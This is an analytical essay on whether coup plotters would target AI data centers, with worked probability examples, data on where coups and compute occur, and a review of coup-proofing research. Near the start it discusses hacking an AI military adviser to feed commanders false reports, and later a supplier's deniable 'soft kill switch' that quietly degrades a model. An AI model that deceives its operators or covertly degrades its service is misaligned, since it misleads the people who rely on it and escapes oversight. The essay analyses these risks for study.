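| Hacking | Very good hacking tools | Change what the AI does until someone notices | A shutdown, or a clean copy of the system |
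| Official order | A ministry that the company recognizes | Stop a service | A court, or a company that refuses |
| Occupation | Armed troops | Switch a site off and keep people out | Spare capacity at other sites |

Plotters who control an AI system from inside still rely on computers that someone else may be able to switch off. Turkey's plotters had this problem in 2016, when they held the state broadcaster's studio but not the satellite company that carried its signal. Officers who hacked an AI military adviser would face the same problem, because its operator could shut it down and loyal troops could cut power to the data center.

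Plotters might therefore send soldiers to the site to keep the adviser running. But the operator's engineers could still shut it down remotely, and if the soldiers cut the network links to prevent this, they would also make the adviser unreachable.

Even so, a shutdown might come too late. If the false report persuades a commander to move his troops in the first hour, he cannot easily undo that by the third hour. He has now joined an illegal coup, which gives him a strong reason to want it to succeed.

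Shutting the adviser down could also hurt the government. Loyal officers would lose a system they relied on and might do nothing, which is often all that plotters need from the rest of the army. But if the adviser shut down suddenly, everyone would know that its last report might have been false. The government would do better if its officers had practiced working without the system and knew which people to call.

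Insiders can lose their access. When Microsoft disconnected the International Criminal Court's prosecutor from his email, his rank did not let him keep the account. An officer who uses his clearance to attack the adviser could lose his access just as suddenly if a colleague notices. Locking out a chief executive or a president is harder because the people who would close his account work for him.

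Those people can still refuse to help, as the Moscow plotters of 1991 feared their troops would. Davidson says a company could not tell all its employees about a coup and expect them to keep quiet. The danger he describes grows as AI replaces employees, because fewer people can then refuse or warn anyone.

Filan asked why opponents couldn't put their own AI on a president's robots. Davidson answered that the government controls the robots, so nobody else can install software on them. This is partly an argument for physical control, since an opponent with equally good AI may still be helpless if the other side has the machines. But soldiers who captured a depot full of robots would still need someone able to load new software.

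Physical control matters most when a plot needs AI for a long time. Plotters who used a hacked AI adviser to deliver a false report might need it for only an hour. A leader who had replaced his officials with millions of AI workers would need their data centers to run every day, and anyone who could cut the power to those sites could stop his government from working.

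## When would a data center be a prime target?

Coup plotters have few troops and little time, so sending soldiers to a data center leaves fewer for the palace or the television station. A data center is a prime target only if seizing it would raise the chance of success more than the best other use of those troops, no matter how valuable the site is to the government.

### The test, with invented numbers

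Suppose the plotters have chosen the men who will arrest the president and have one company of soldiers left over. Using invented figures, say the coup has a 30 percent chance of succeeding if the company stays in reserve and a 45 percent chance if it takes the national broadcaster.

The value of sending the company to the data center depends on how much the state relies on AI. If the state barely relies on it, taking the site gives a 33 percent chance of success, slightly better than keeping the company in reserve but 12 points worse than taking the broadcaster. If policing, drones and advice to commanders all depend on the site, taking it gives a 55 percent chance, ten points better than taking the broadcaster.

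A data center should be compared with other targets that the same number of troops could seize. A campus the size of OpenAI's in Abilene might take three companies of soldiers to hold. The same three companies could instead take the broadcaster, the airport and the road from the nearest loyal barracks, which might give the coup a 60 percent chance of success. The data center would then be the worse choice even where the state relies on it heavily. Distance also counts against a data center, because soldiers who spend two hours driving to it can't help in the capital during that time. The Modern War Institute reports that firms are planning 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

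The difference between 33 and 55 percent depends on four conditions:

- The state depends on AI within hours.
- The service cannot move elsewhere.
- The plotters can use the site or deny it to the government.
- Other units can see that the government has lost it.

Suppose the extra 22 points disappear unless all four conditions hold, and let *c* be the chance that all four hold. The data center then gives the plotters an average chance of 33 + 22*c* percent, which is above the broadcaster's 45 percent only if *c* is above 12/22, or about 0.55. If the plotters are 80 percent sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent, *c* is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The data center then gives them a 42 percent chance, so the broadcaster is the better target. They would have to be about 86 percent sure of each condition before the data center became the better choice.

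The conditions are probably related. A government that depends heavily on AI has more reason to pay for spare capacity, so the countries an outage would harm most may also be the ones best able to move their work elsewhere.

### How far do armed forces and governments rely on AI?

The best evidence comes from the United States, which went to war with Iran in February 2026. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) calls the war the first conflict in which the American military has used the most advanced AI systems on such a scale. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's model Claude helped speed up the airstrikes. On 2 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks.

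Other governments are also adopting AI and cloud computing for defense. Gupta writes that India demonstrated AI-assisted targeting in its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Amazon and Google supply cloud computing to Israel's civilian agencies and defense ministry under a contract called Project Nimbus.

This shows that armed forces use AI, but not that they would be helpless within hours of losing it. Choosing targets faster is useful in a long air campaign against a foreign enemy. In a coup, the government first has to find out which of its own battalions are loyal, and software that recognizes enemy vehicles doesn't help when both sides drive the same ones. AI that searched officers' messages or tracked their phones would be more useful, but little public evidence shows how many governments could do this at short notice.

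The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that the dependence is not yet that deep. When the department designated the company a supply chain risk in March, in the middle of the war, OpenAI stepped in within hours, according to Gupta. Moving the work to a new supplier takes much longer than agreeing on one, but the department was evidently willing to risk some disruption.

Drones could make the loss of a data center matter sooner. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore, because SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, had decided not to activate Starlink in the area. Those drones lacked a satellite link, not an AI model, but drones steered by a distant data center would fail just as abruptly if they lost access to it. If a government were relying on such drones to stop a rebel column, its defense would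 fail within minutes of losing the data center.

The armies that have recently attempted coups are probably a long way from running their command systems through AI data centers. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit, Niger, mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages of critical supplies, according to Ben Hammou's analysis on allAfrica. An army that struggles to supply a garrison is unlikely to have such a system.

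### Could the government do without the site?

A government can carry on after losing one of five equal sites, but it may not be able to after losing a single dominant one. The United States looks very safe by this measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Most of them could not run large AI models, but the biggest AI sites are also numerous. In September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites worldwide, many of them American, and estimated that they held 44 percent of global AI compute.

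A country's total data center capacity can be misleading, though, because secret work can't move to just any building. Microsoft reserves two of its cloud regions, each a group of data centers, for the Defense Department, and Amazon has similar regions, according to The Intercept. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, experts say the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they lose, particularly in wartime. The capacity that matters in a coup may therefore be far more concentrated than the country's total.

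The most urgent military work may run outside large data centers. Google sells small modular data centers for use on bases or near battlefields, and provides the Pentagon with networks that are not connected to the public internet. An army that ran its drones from equipment like this would still be able to fly them after plotters seized a large data center across the country.

Smaller countries have less other computing power to use if a data center is seized. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana appears to have more computing power than every major publicly reported AI data center in Europe combined. A government that put all its AI work on one national campus could not move it to another site in the country. It could use sites abroad, but only if it had arranged this before the coup.

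### Could plotters deny the service, and would anyone notice?

Soldiers can switch off a data center far more easily than they can use it, but first they have to find the right one. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that it may not be clear, even from inside, which services a data center supports, and that the provider may not know either. He was explaining why it is hard to judge whether an army may lawfully bomb a data center, but plotters would face the same uncertainty. The Turkish soldiers who raided Turkcell's data center in 2016 found that it was not in operation. Officers at the defense ministry might know which servers run the command system, but plotters with such inside knowledge may not need to raid the building.

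The last condition comes from Singh's theory, in which an officer joins the side he expects to win. A July 2026 playbook from the Council on Foreign Relations similarly warns American officials that perceptions can determine how a coup turns out. Seizing a data center would probably do less to shape those perceptions than seizing a television station, because viewers can tell when a station has been taken, while most officers could not say where an AI data center is.

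Officers would notice the loss of the service, because screens would go blank and drones would stay on the ground. But they could not tell from this who was winning, or even that a coup was under way, since outages also happen without one. Amazon's cloud, for example, failed in October 2025 because of a software fault. The plotters would have to announce that they had caused the outage, and they would want a broadcaster to do so. A captured data center might therefore add to the effect of a captured television station but not replace it.

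The visibility of a seizure matters less if the outage itself stops loyal troops. For example, grounding the drones that would have spotted a rebel column helps the rebels even if no other unit hears about the outage. That advantage would shrink once loyal commanders sent out a helicopter or phoned one another.

### Coups and compute are mostly in different countries

Most coup attempts since 2020 have taken place in Africa. According to Index on Censorship, Powell and Thyne counted 13 there from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. The table also includes Mali's 2020 coup and the attempts of 2025 and 2026 described earlier. The right-hand column is based on a count by University of Oxford researchers, who found that South Africa was the only African country with data centers capable of AI work, as iAfrica reported.

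| Country | Coup attempts, 2020–2026 | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | Failed 2021, succeeded 2023, failed 2026 | None |
| Sudan | One failed and one succeeded 2021, failed 2023 | None |
| Burkina Faso | Two succeeded 2022 | None |
| Mali | Succeeded 2020, succeeded 2021 | None |
| Guinea-Bissau | Failed 2022, succeeded 2025 | None |
| Chad | Succeeded 2021 | None |
| Guinea | Succeeded 2021 | None |
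| Gabon | Succeeded 2023 | None |
| Madagascar | Succeeded 2025 | None |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | Failed 2022 | None |
| Benin | Failed 2025 | None |

The Oxford researchers found the most AI data centers in the United States (26), China (22), Germany (7) and Singapore (6). No coup has succeeded in any of these countries since 2020. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), says that more than 150 countries have no AI data centers.

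South Korea comes closest to being on both lists. It has four AI data centers by the Oxford count, but President Yoon's troops went to parliament and the election commission in December 2024. Even this overlap depends on what counts as an AI data center, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea. Some researchers also class the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 as an attempted coup, but the crowd went to where Congress was certifying the election.

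The African countries in the table had no AI data centers to take, so the table doesn't show that plotters considered data centers and rejected them. Most compute is in rich, stable countries, where coups are rare for reasons that have little to do with AI, so the past six years contain almost no tests of whether plotters would target a data center. This could change as companies build in more countries. The Modern War Institute points to very large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman, and to new clusters of data centers in Malaysia.

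### Rented, hosted and home-grown compute

What plotters could seize depends on where a country's compute is and who owns it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) treats these separately. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one supply chain activity takes place on Swiss territory. Neither where a company has its headquarters nor where its site is located is enough to show that a government controls the work.

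**States that rent compute abroad** have no building at home for plotters to seize. Gupta writes that 90 percent of India's AI compute runs on American servers, even though the government's own program has deployed more than 38,000 GPUs. Plotters in such a country could cut its network links to the outside world, as Myanmar's army did, but their target would then be a telephone company, and they would cut off their own side too.

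Plotters could also try to persuade the supplier that they were now the government. Gupta imagines a war between two countries that use the same cloud company, whose decisions about service could settle the outcome. A supplier would have similar power in a coup, and it might not openly choose a side. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which a company slows its responses or substitutes an older model, and can plausibly deny having done so. Either a loyal general or the plotters might blame the network for the poor service.

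**States that host foreign-owned campuses** have a building to seize, but it may matter little to their own government. Foreign companies own all four of South Africa's AI data centers. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that building them locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign entities run them. A campus in the Gulf might mostly serve users in Asia and Europe. Shutting it down would anger its owner and customers but would not disrupt the ruler's police and army.

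Taking such a site could also bring foreigners into the fight. In August 2026, when rebels in Niger took the air base that houses Russian forces, the presidential guard recaptured it with Russian help, according to a diplomatic source quoted by Ehigiator. Foreign soldiers are not usually stationed at data centers, so help would take longer to arrive. But a foreign government whose companies had billions of dollars at stake would have an extra reason to back the ruler. A hosted campus would be a prime target only if the host had also moved its own security systems there.

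**States that are home to leading AI developers** are the most likely to depend on AI, but they also have the most backup capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China has less backup capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centers are Chinese, and Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But China also has many smaller sites, and plotters would have to seize a lot of them to cause a serious shortage.

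Well-placed plotters in these countries could also give the developer orders instead of sending troops. Any sites in the United States or China that passed the test would probably be the few that handle classified work, which are also likely to be the best guarded.

A middle-sized country would best fit the hypothetical 55 percent case if it had built one national data center campus, moved its police and military systems there, and kept little spare capacity. None of the African countries in the table is close to matching this description.

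### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are the best evidence that an enemy may consider a data center worth attacking. According to The Intercept, they were the first deliberate wartime attacks on privately owned data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched the drones in the first days of the American and Israeli bombing campaign. Accounts differ on how many sites it hit directly. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* says Iran targeted two in the United Arab Emirates and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain.

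The outages affected banks and payment platforms, among others. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to draw attention to the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether the centers supported such work or whether the strikes hindered any army.

About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion OpenAI project, but did not strike it.

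The financial effects are easier to see than the military ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model of ten countries, the Emirates offer the best returns on a new data center in peacetime but fall to sixth in a long war. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked in an interview with Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

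In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model competition between states. Each country tries to increase its own compute, electricity, water and skilled workforce, and can try to reduce its rival's. They compare this to air power's dependence on airfields, which an enemy can find and bomb. The model has no numbers in it yet, and they present its forecasts as notional.

This reasoning does not apply to coups. Iran could gain from the damage itself, because it cost American companies money and frightened investors away from Iran's neighbors. Plotters gain only if, within hours, loyal forces fail to act or undecided officers change sides. Destroying a $20 billion campus that they hope to inherit might not cause either. A drone attack also requires no troops at the site, whereas plotters who want to keep a site need soldiers there for as long as the coup lasts, and under the test those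 soldiers count against seizing it.

Capturing a data center could make sense in some wars. The Modern War Institute suggests that China might want to seize Taiwan's new AI sites intact during an invasion, and that Russia might seize data centers in northern Europe. An invader could bring its own engineers and take months to get the machines working, while coup plotters usually have a day or two and must rely on whichever technicians are on shift.

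The strikes do support one of the four conditions, since they show that an outage at a few sites can quickly affect many people. It is doubtful that this would help plotters, because people who cannot pay for food during an outage may blame the soldiers who have just claimed power.

### Does compute pass to whoever holds the state?

Plotters might instead gain control of compute by taking the state first, which is how they have generally gained control of oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) also draws lessons for AI from the fight for sovereign oil. If the comparison holds, it would make sense for plotters to ignore data centers until they have taken power.

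The way foreign governments deal with coups supports this view. According to the Council on Foreign Relations playbook, isolating coup leaders is essential to reversing a coup, but once they have consolidated power, officials who want to influence what happens next have to engage with them. A cloud company would probably follow its own government's lead.

Compute is harder to take over than oil, however. Oil stays in the ground while a new ruler negotiates, but a foreign company can end a rental agreement immediately. Chips also age quickly, so owners replace them every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If a ruler lost access to new chips and models, the data center would fall further behind each year.

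A new ruler might own a data center and still depend on a foreign company for the models that make it useful. India has a similar problem with its French-made Rafale fighters. Gupta reports that Indian analysts describe the purchase as buying a jet "without its brain". France kept the source code for the radar and the mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons.

The comparison with oil also fails if AI helps to defend the ruler during the coup itself. Drones and police cameras that run through a data center might stop a rebel column on its way to the palace, which an oil field cannot do. Plotters then could not wait until after the coup to take over the site, because leaving it in the ruler's hands could make the coup fail. For now, the oil comparison fits nearly every country where soldiers have recently tried to take power, but it will fit less well wherever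 rulers come to depend on AI to find and stop rebels in the first few hours.

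## How do rulers guard against coups, and does it work?

Rulers who fear a coup usually prepare well in advance by choosing who commands the troops near the capital and building other forces that can fight those troops. Political scientists call such measures coup-proofing. There is fairly good evidence that some of these measures help defeat coups, but much weaker evidence that they discourage soldiers from attempting them. The measures can also create new dangers for the ruler.

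### Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Much of the later research starts from *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), a RAND Corporation analyst's study of why coups had become rare in Arab states once notorious for them. Plotters attempted 55 coups in those states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Quinlivan counted 15 successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad then seized power and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. By then, Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for 20 years, despite a crushing defeat in Kuwait and a large uprising.

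The rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or to members of their own tribe or religious group. A ruler's cousin has good reason not to join a plot, because he would probably lose his position if the ruler fell. But these groups were small. The royal family made up about 0.2 percent of Saudis, Saddam's tribe about 0.1 percent of Iraqis, and Assad's religious minority, the Alawites, 12 percent of Syrians.

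Quinlivan calculated that the Alawites could just about police Syria, but could not also fill an army large enough to face Israel. Of every 1,000 Syrians, 120 were Alawites, and about 11.4 percent of those were men between 20 and 39. If all of these men joined the security forces, the forces would have 13.7 members for every 1,000 people. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000, but a force trying to keep order during an internal conflict may need as many as 20, as in Northern Ireland. Assad therefore had to arm many people he did not fully trust, and he needed another force to keep them in check.

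Building such a force is called counterbalancing. The force must be close enough to the capital, and well enough armed, to stop rebels from reaching the ruler, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It also needs its own chain of command, so that a disloyal defense minister can't order it to stay in its barracks.

In Saudi Arabia, the regular army lives in military cities near the borders. The National Guard recruits from tribes that stayed loyal to the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929. Its main garrisons lie between the army and the capital, and other Guard units protect the oil installations in the east. The air force restricts fuel on training flights, which limits how far a rebellious pilot could fly.

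In June 1973, Iraq's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the country's rulers. To avoid relying on one security chief again, they set up several agencies with overlapping jobs. One, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to put agents in every army formation. Saddam also relied on the Republican Guard, which had only one large brigade when he invaded Iran in 1980. The war forced him to expand it to 28 brigades, far more than he could fill from his hometown of Tikrit, so he recruited more widely. After the 1991 war he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

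Hafez al-Assad's worst threat came from his brother Rifaat, who commanded the Defense Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. After Hafez fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him, and he brought other trusted units into the capital. The two sides confronted each other for about a month in early 1984, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Hafez later sent him abroad and reduced the Defense Companies to a regular division. Putting a close relative in charge of a parallel force had not prevented that force from becoming a threat, but Hafez had other parallel forces to block it.

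### Making a plot harder to organize

Rival intelligence services help a ruler because each has a reason to report what the others miss or conceal. An agency that hides a plot risks punishment if a competitor uncovers it. This works only if each agency has its own way to reach the ruler. Assad mostly telephoned his subordinates and accepted calls from only a few people, perhaps three or four security chiefs.

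Rotating commanders keeps them from building a personal following. The political scientist Risa Brooks writes that Saddam's regular rotations and purges left few officers in place long enough to think about a coup, let alone organize one. A new commander doesn't know which of his officers he could trust with a secret. Some rulers also discourage commanders of different units from communicating directly, so that any coordination has to go through the capital.

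These restrictions work because every additional conspirator might inform. Suppose each one has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away. A plot of ten people then has about a 60 percent chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁰). If the plotters need 40 people because no single officer commands enough troops, the chance falls to 13 percent.

Quinlivan adds that training officers well can protect the ruler. Skilled officers can judge how much force they would need to defeat the parallel army, so they want more units and more detailed plans, which are harder to hide. This argument is plausible but assumes that officers plan a coup as a battle. If Singh is right that a coup depends on what officers expect one another to do, a well-trained plotter might conclude that he doesn't need to defeat the parallel army.

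Rulers enrich officers so that they have something to lose. Saudi Arabia and Iraq paid for their parallel forces with oil revenue. Syria had less money, so the regime handed out valuable import licenses and let security officials profit from smuggling. Albrecht and Eibl noted in *Build Barracks, Not Schools!* (2015) that coup attempts in the Middle East had fallen greatly since the late 1970s, but that nobody had established which of these methods was responsible for the decline.

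### What De Bruin's data show

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived. They may have had other advantages, so his study can't measure how well their methods worked. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, criticizes many earlier studies for the same reason and says she looked at rulers who fell as well as those who lasted. None of Quinlivan's three regimes has since fallen to a coup, though an American invasion removed Saddam in 2003 and rebels drove out Assad's son in December 2024.

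De Bruin (2021) presented a data set in the *Journal of Peace Research* that covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs, to record who commanded each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. These details let her identify the forces capable of resisting the army.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with parallel forces, but that these rulers did not face fewer attempts. To learn why counterbalancing helps, she also examined 16 attempts, 12 of which failed. Counterbalancing might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet. The cases gave more support to another explanation, that members of the parallel force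 have a reason to fight. New rulers might disband a guard that was loyal to the old one, and plotters can't credibly promise to keep it. Its members may therefore resist a coup that other soldiers would join.

Military strength probably doesn't explain the result in De Bruin's 2020 book, even though rulers with strong armies might be better at both building guards and defeating coups. According to The Strategy Bridge's review of the book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, military strength was only weakly correlated with either coup success or counterbalancing.

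A newer study suggests that guards help by making leaders harder to capture. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, recorded what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had created a presidential guard, and more likely to succeed if they did capture the leader, as Luttwak's advice implies. But capture may partly be a sign that a coup was already going well, so the study doesn't prove that the guard decided the outcome in each case.

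### The risks of creating a new force

De Bruin finds that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Soldiers may resent the money and status that go to a rival force, and they have a reason to act before it is ready.

In this example with invented numbers, creating a guard first raises a ruler's risk of losing power and then lowers it. Suppose he faces a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk is 5 percent. In the first year after he creates the guard, the army's anger raises the chance of an attempt to 16 percent. The guard is too inexperienced to help, so half of attempts still succeed and his risk rises to 8 percent. After that, the chance of an attempt returns to 10 percent a year, but only 30 percent of attempts succeed, so his yearly risk falls to 3 percent.

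The ruler with a guard has a 10.8 percent chance of falling within two years, compared with 9.8 percent if he had done nothing. Over three years his risk is slightly lower with the guard than without it, and over five years it is 18.6 percent instead of 22.6 percent.

The type of force a ruler creates seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. A ruler who creates a guard can still be overthrown, as Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, was by soldiers in 1966.

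Sometimes the guard itself takes power. General Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard when he overthrew the elected president in 2023, and the officer who removed Gabon's President Bongo a month later also led the guard there. Niger's presidential guard then helped Tchiani survive a coup attempt by soldiers in Niamey in August 2026.

A coup can also turn into a war if two armed forces are willing to fight each other. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes one more likely. She compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

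However, another De Bruin study, *Will there be blood?* (2019), examined deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that coups against rulers who counterbalanced were no more violent than others. Both results can be true if a counterweight rarely changes how bloody a coup is but occasionally keeps the losing side fighting. A few such wars could still kill many people.

### Do precautions cause coups, or does fear of coups cause precautions?

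Researchers disagree about whether coup-proofing reduces the number of coup attempts. Powell concluded in his doctoral dissertation that it prevents coups effectively. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing gives rulers time but leaves the underlying risk high.

Researchers may disagree partly because they measure coup-proofing differently. De Bruin's results concern one precaution, separate armed forces, while other studies combine many. An article that shares Quinlivan's title, *Coup-proofing*, uses a range of indicators to rate 76 countries between 1965 and 2005 on a single scale. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, asked whether her findings on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing.

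A deeper problem is that rulers who expect a coup take more precautions, which can make a useful precaution look harmful. Suppose there are 100 high-risk countries and 100 low-risk ones, and that a counterweight cuts the yearly chance of a coup attempt by a quarter, from 20 to 15 percent in the high-risk countries and from 4 to 3 percent in the low-risk ones. Most rulers of high-risk countries build one, and most rulers of low-risk countries don't.

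| | With a counterweight | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk countries | 80 countries, 12 attempts | 20 countries, 4 attempts |
| Low-risk countries | 20 countries, 0.6 attempts | 80 countries, 3.2 attempts |
| Total | 100 countries, 12.6 attempts | 100 countries, 7.2 attempts |

In the totals, counterweights are associated with 75 percent more coup attempts, but they may not be the cause. Rulers may create them because they already face a higher risk of a coup. Comparing countries at similar risk doesn't fully solve this problem, because a ruler may know about discontent among soldiers that no data set records. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out this explanation for the rise in attempts after a ruler creates a new force.

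*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) gives some support to that explanation. Kyzym argues that dictators manage to divide their forces without provoking the army by doing so after a coup has failed. He used difference-in-differences to compare the change in counterbalancing in dictatorships that had survived a failed coup with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without the failed coups. He found a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing after failed coups.

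If rulers often build new forces just after a coup attempt, some of the danger that follows may come from the discontent that caused the first attempt. But Kyzym's finding suggests that some rulers avoid the worst of the risk by waiting for a good moment, such as just after defeating a coup, when they can arrest or dismiss the officers most likely to object.

The finding that counterbalancing makes coups fail has a different weakness. Plotters choose when to strike, so a strong guard may deter the weakest plots. The attempts that still go ahead would then be unusually strong, and the guard would look less effective than it was. But a ruler who can afford a good guard and find loyal men to fill it may be hard to overthrow for other reasons, which would make the guard look more effective than it was.

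Some rulers inherit the security forces that protect them. *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2021) traces part of structural coup-proofing to institutions that countries inherited from colonial powers. In Syria, for example, the French had recruited heavily from minorities, including the Alawites. Because an inherited force can't have been created in response to the current ruler's fears, it can help researchers study whether such forces affect the risk of coups. But colonial rule also affected ethnic divisions and the economy, which influence coups too.

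### The cost in war

Precautions against the army can make it worse at fighting foreign enemies. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Quinlivan reports that Egypt gave its tanks to new brigades that led the offensive across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to Assad's guard and two divisions that it held in reserve, so the divisions that launched the surprise attack had none. The guard seems to have lost many of its T-62s in an attack on the third day.

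The lack of coordination can be extreme. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge tests the connection by comparing North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their 1980–1988 war. She finds that authoritarian governments facing serious coup threats tend to organize their armies in ways that waste military power. Those with ambitious aims abroad and little fear of a coup tend to adopt more effective practices. She also finds differences within countries, both over time and between units, which are hard to explain by general factors such as national culture.

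Iraq is Talmadge's most useful case because its army improved under the same ruler. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) uses declassified documents to show that Iraq fought much better late in the Iran-Iraq War because Saddam's view of the threats he faced had changed. Quinlivan's account fits this explanation. Saddam and his commanders reportedly met in March 1987 and considered the possibility that Iraq might lose. The regime then enlarged the Republican Guard, transferred capable officers to it and drafted college students. Saddam could relax some of his precautions against coups once defeat seemed more dangerous than his own officers.

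Weakening the army may still make sense for the ruler personally. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki of Iraq divided and politicized the security forces, which then performed badly against the Islamic State in 2014. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq*, De Bruin argued that this was rational because a coup is a much more serious matter for an individual leader. Defence-in-Depth's *Coup Proofing, Insurgencies and Militias* (2015) argues that such policies help explain why the United States and Iran both had to rely on militias in the region.

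### Trading coups for civil wars

Armies weakened in this way also struggle against rebels at home. In *Trading Coups for Civil War*, Powell (2014) attributes the Congolese army's repeated failures, including its defeat by the M23 rebels in 2012, to coup-proofing. He suggests that some leaders don't mind an insurgency, or even benefit from one.

Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that a ruler who fears a coup will hesitate to send even a strong guard against rebels, because the guard would then be far from the palace. Using data on authoritarian governments from 1971 to 2011, Powell tested whether coup-proofing contributes to rebellion mainly when the risk of a coup is high, a pattern he had found in his dissertation.

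Letting a rebellion grow is a risky way to avoid a coup. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth, 2020) reports that coup attempts are about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly a quarter of all coup attempts since 1950 took place during civil wars.

The choice is hardest when the ruler's potential rivals lead large ethnic groups. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) examines why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude such groups from power even though exclusion can lead to civil war. Leaders who share control of the army can't reliably promise not to use it against each other, so each places his own supporters in the security forces to protect himself, which makes the others more afraid of him. A ruler who expels his rivals cuts off their access to the barracks and the capital, but they may return leading a rebellion.

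Roessler (2016) developed this idea into what he calls the coup–civil war trap. In PRIO's summary, bringing a group into government may reduce the risk of civil war but increase the risk of a coup. Excluding a rival group may be too dangerous if it is strong enough to march on the capital. According to a review of the book, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, he finds more power-sharing, fewer rebellions and a higher risk of coups where the government and its challengers are both strong.

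Peace agreements can create the same problem. De Bruin argues that when former enemies join the government, existing officials and officers fear losing status, which gives them a reason to stage a coup. The former rebels also gain resources that make a coup of their own more likely to succeed. Her examples are the coups that followed peace agreements in Guinea-Bissau in 1999 and Burundi in 2001, according to Hamilton College (2022), where she teaches.

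## How could rulers extend coup-proofing to national compute?

Most coup-proofing controls people by determining who commands them, where they live and whom they can talk to. Rulers who wanted to protect their country's computing power would also have to secure buildings and computer accounts, since a disloyal engineer can misuse an AI system from another city. Most of the available measures resemble things rulers already do.

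| Measure | Older counterpart | Plot it would block |
|---|---|---|
| A guard force that answers to the ruler | Saudi National Guard units at oil installations | An army unit storms the site |
| Sites on guarded bases | Loyal garrisons near the capital | A small armed group rushes the site |
| Trusted appointees at the operator | Relatives in command of key units | The operator's executives join a plot |
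| Personal custody of administrator access | Hafez al-Assad's direct calls to his security chiefs | An official gives the AI orders in the ruler's name |
| Remote cut-off in the ruler's hands | Limits on fuel for Saudi training flights | Plotters use the AI at a captured site |
| Compute divided among rival agencies | Overlapping intelligence services | One agency takes over all the state's AI |
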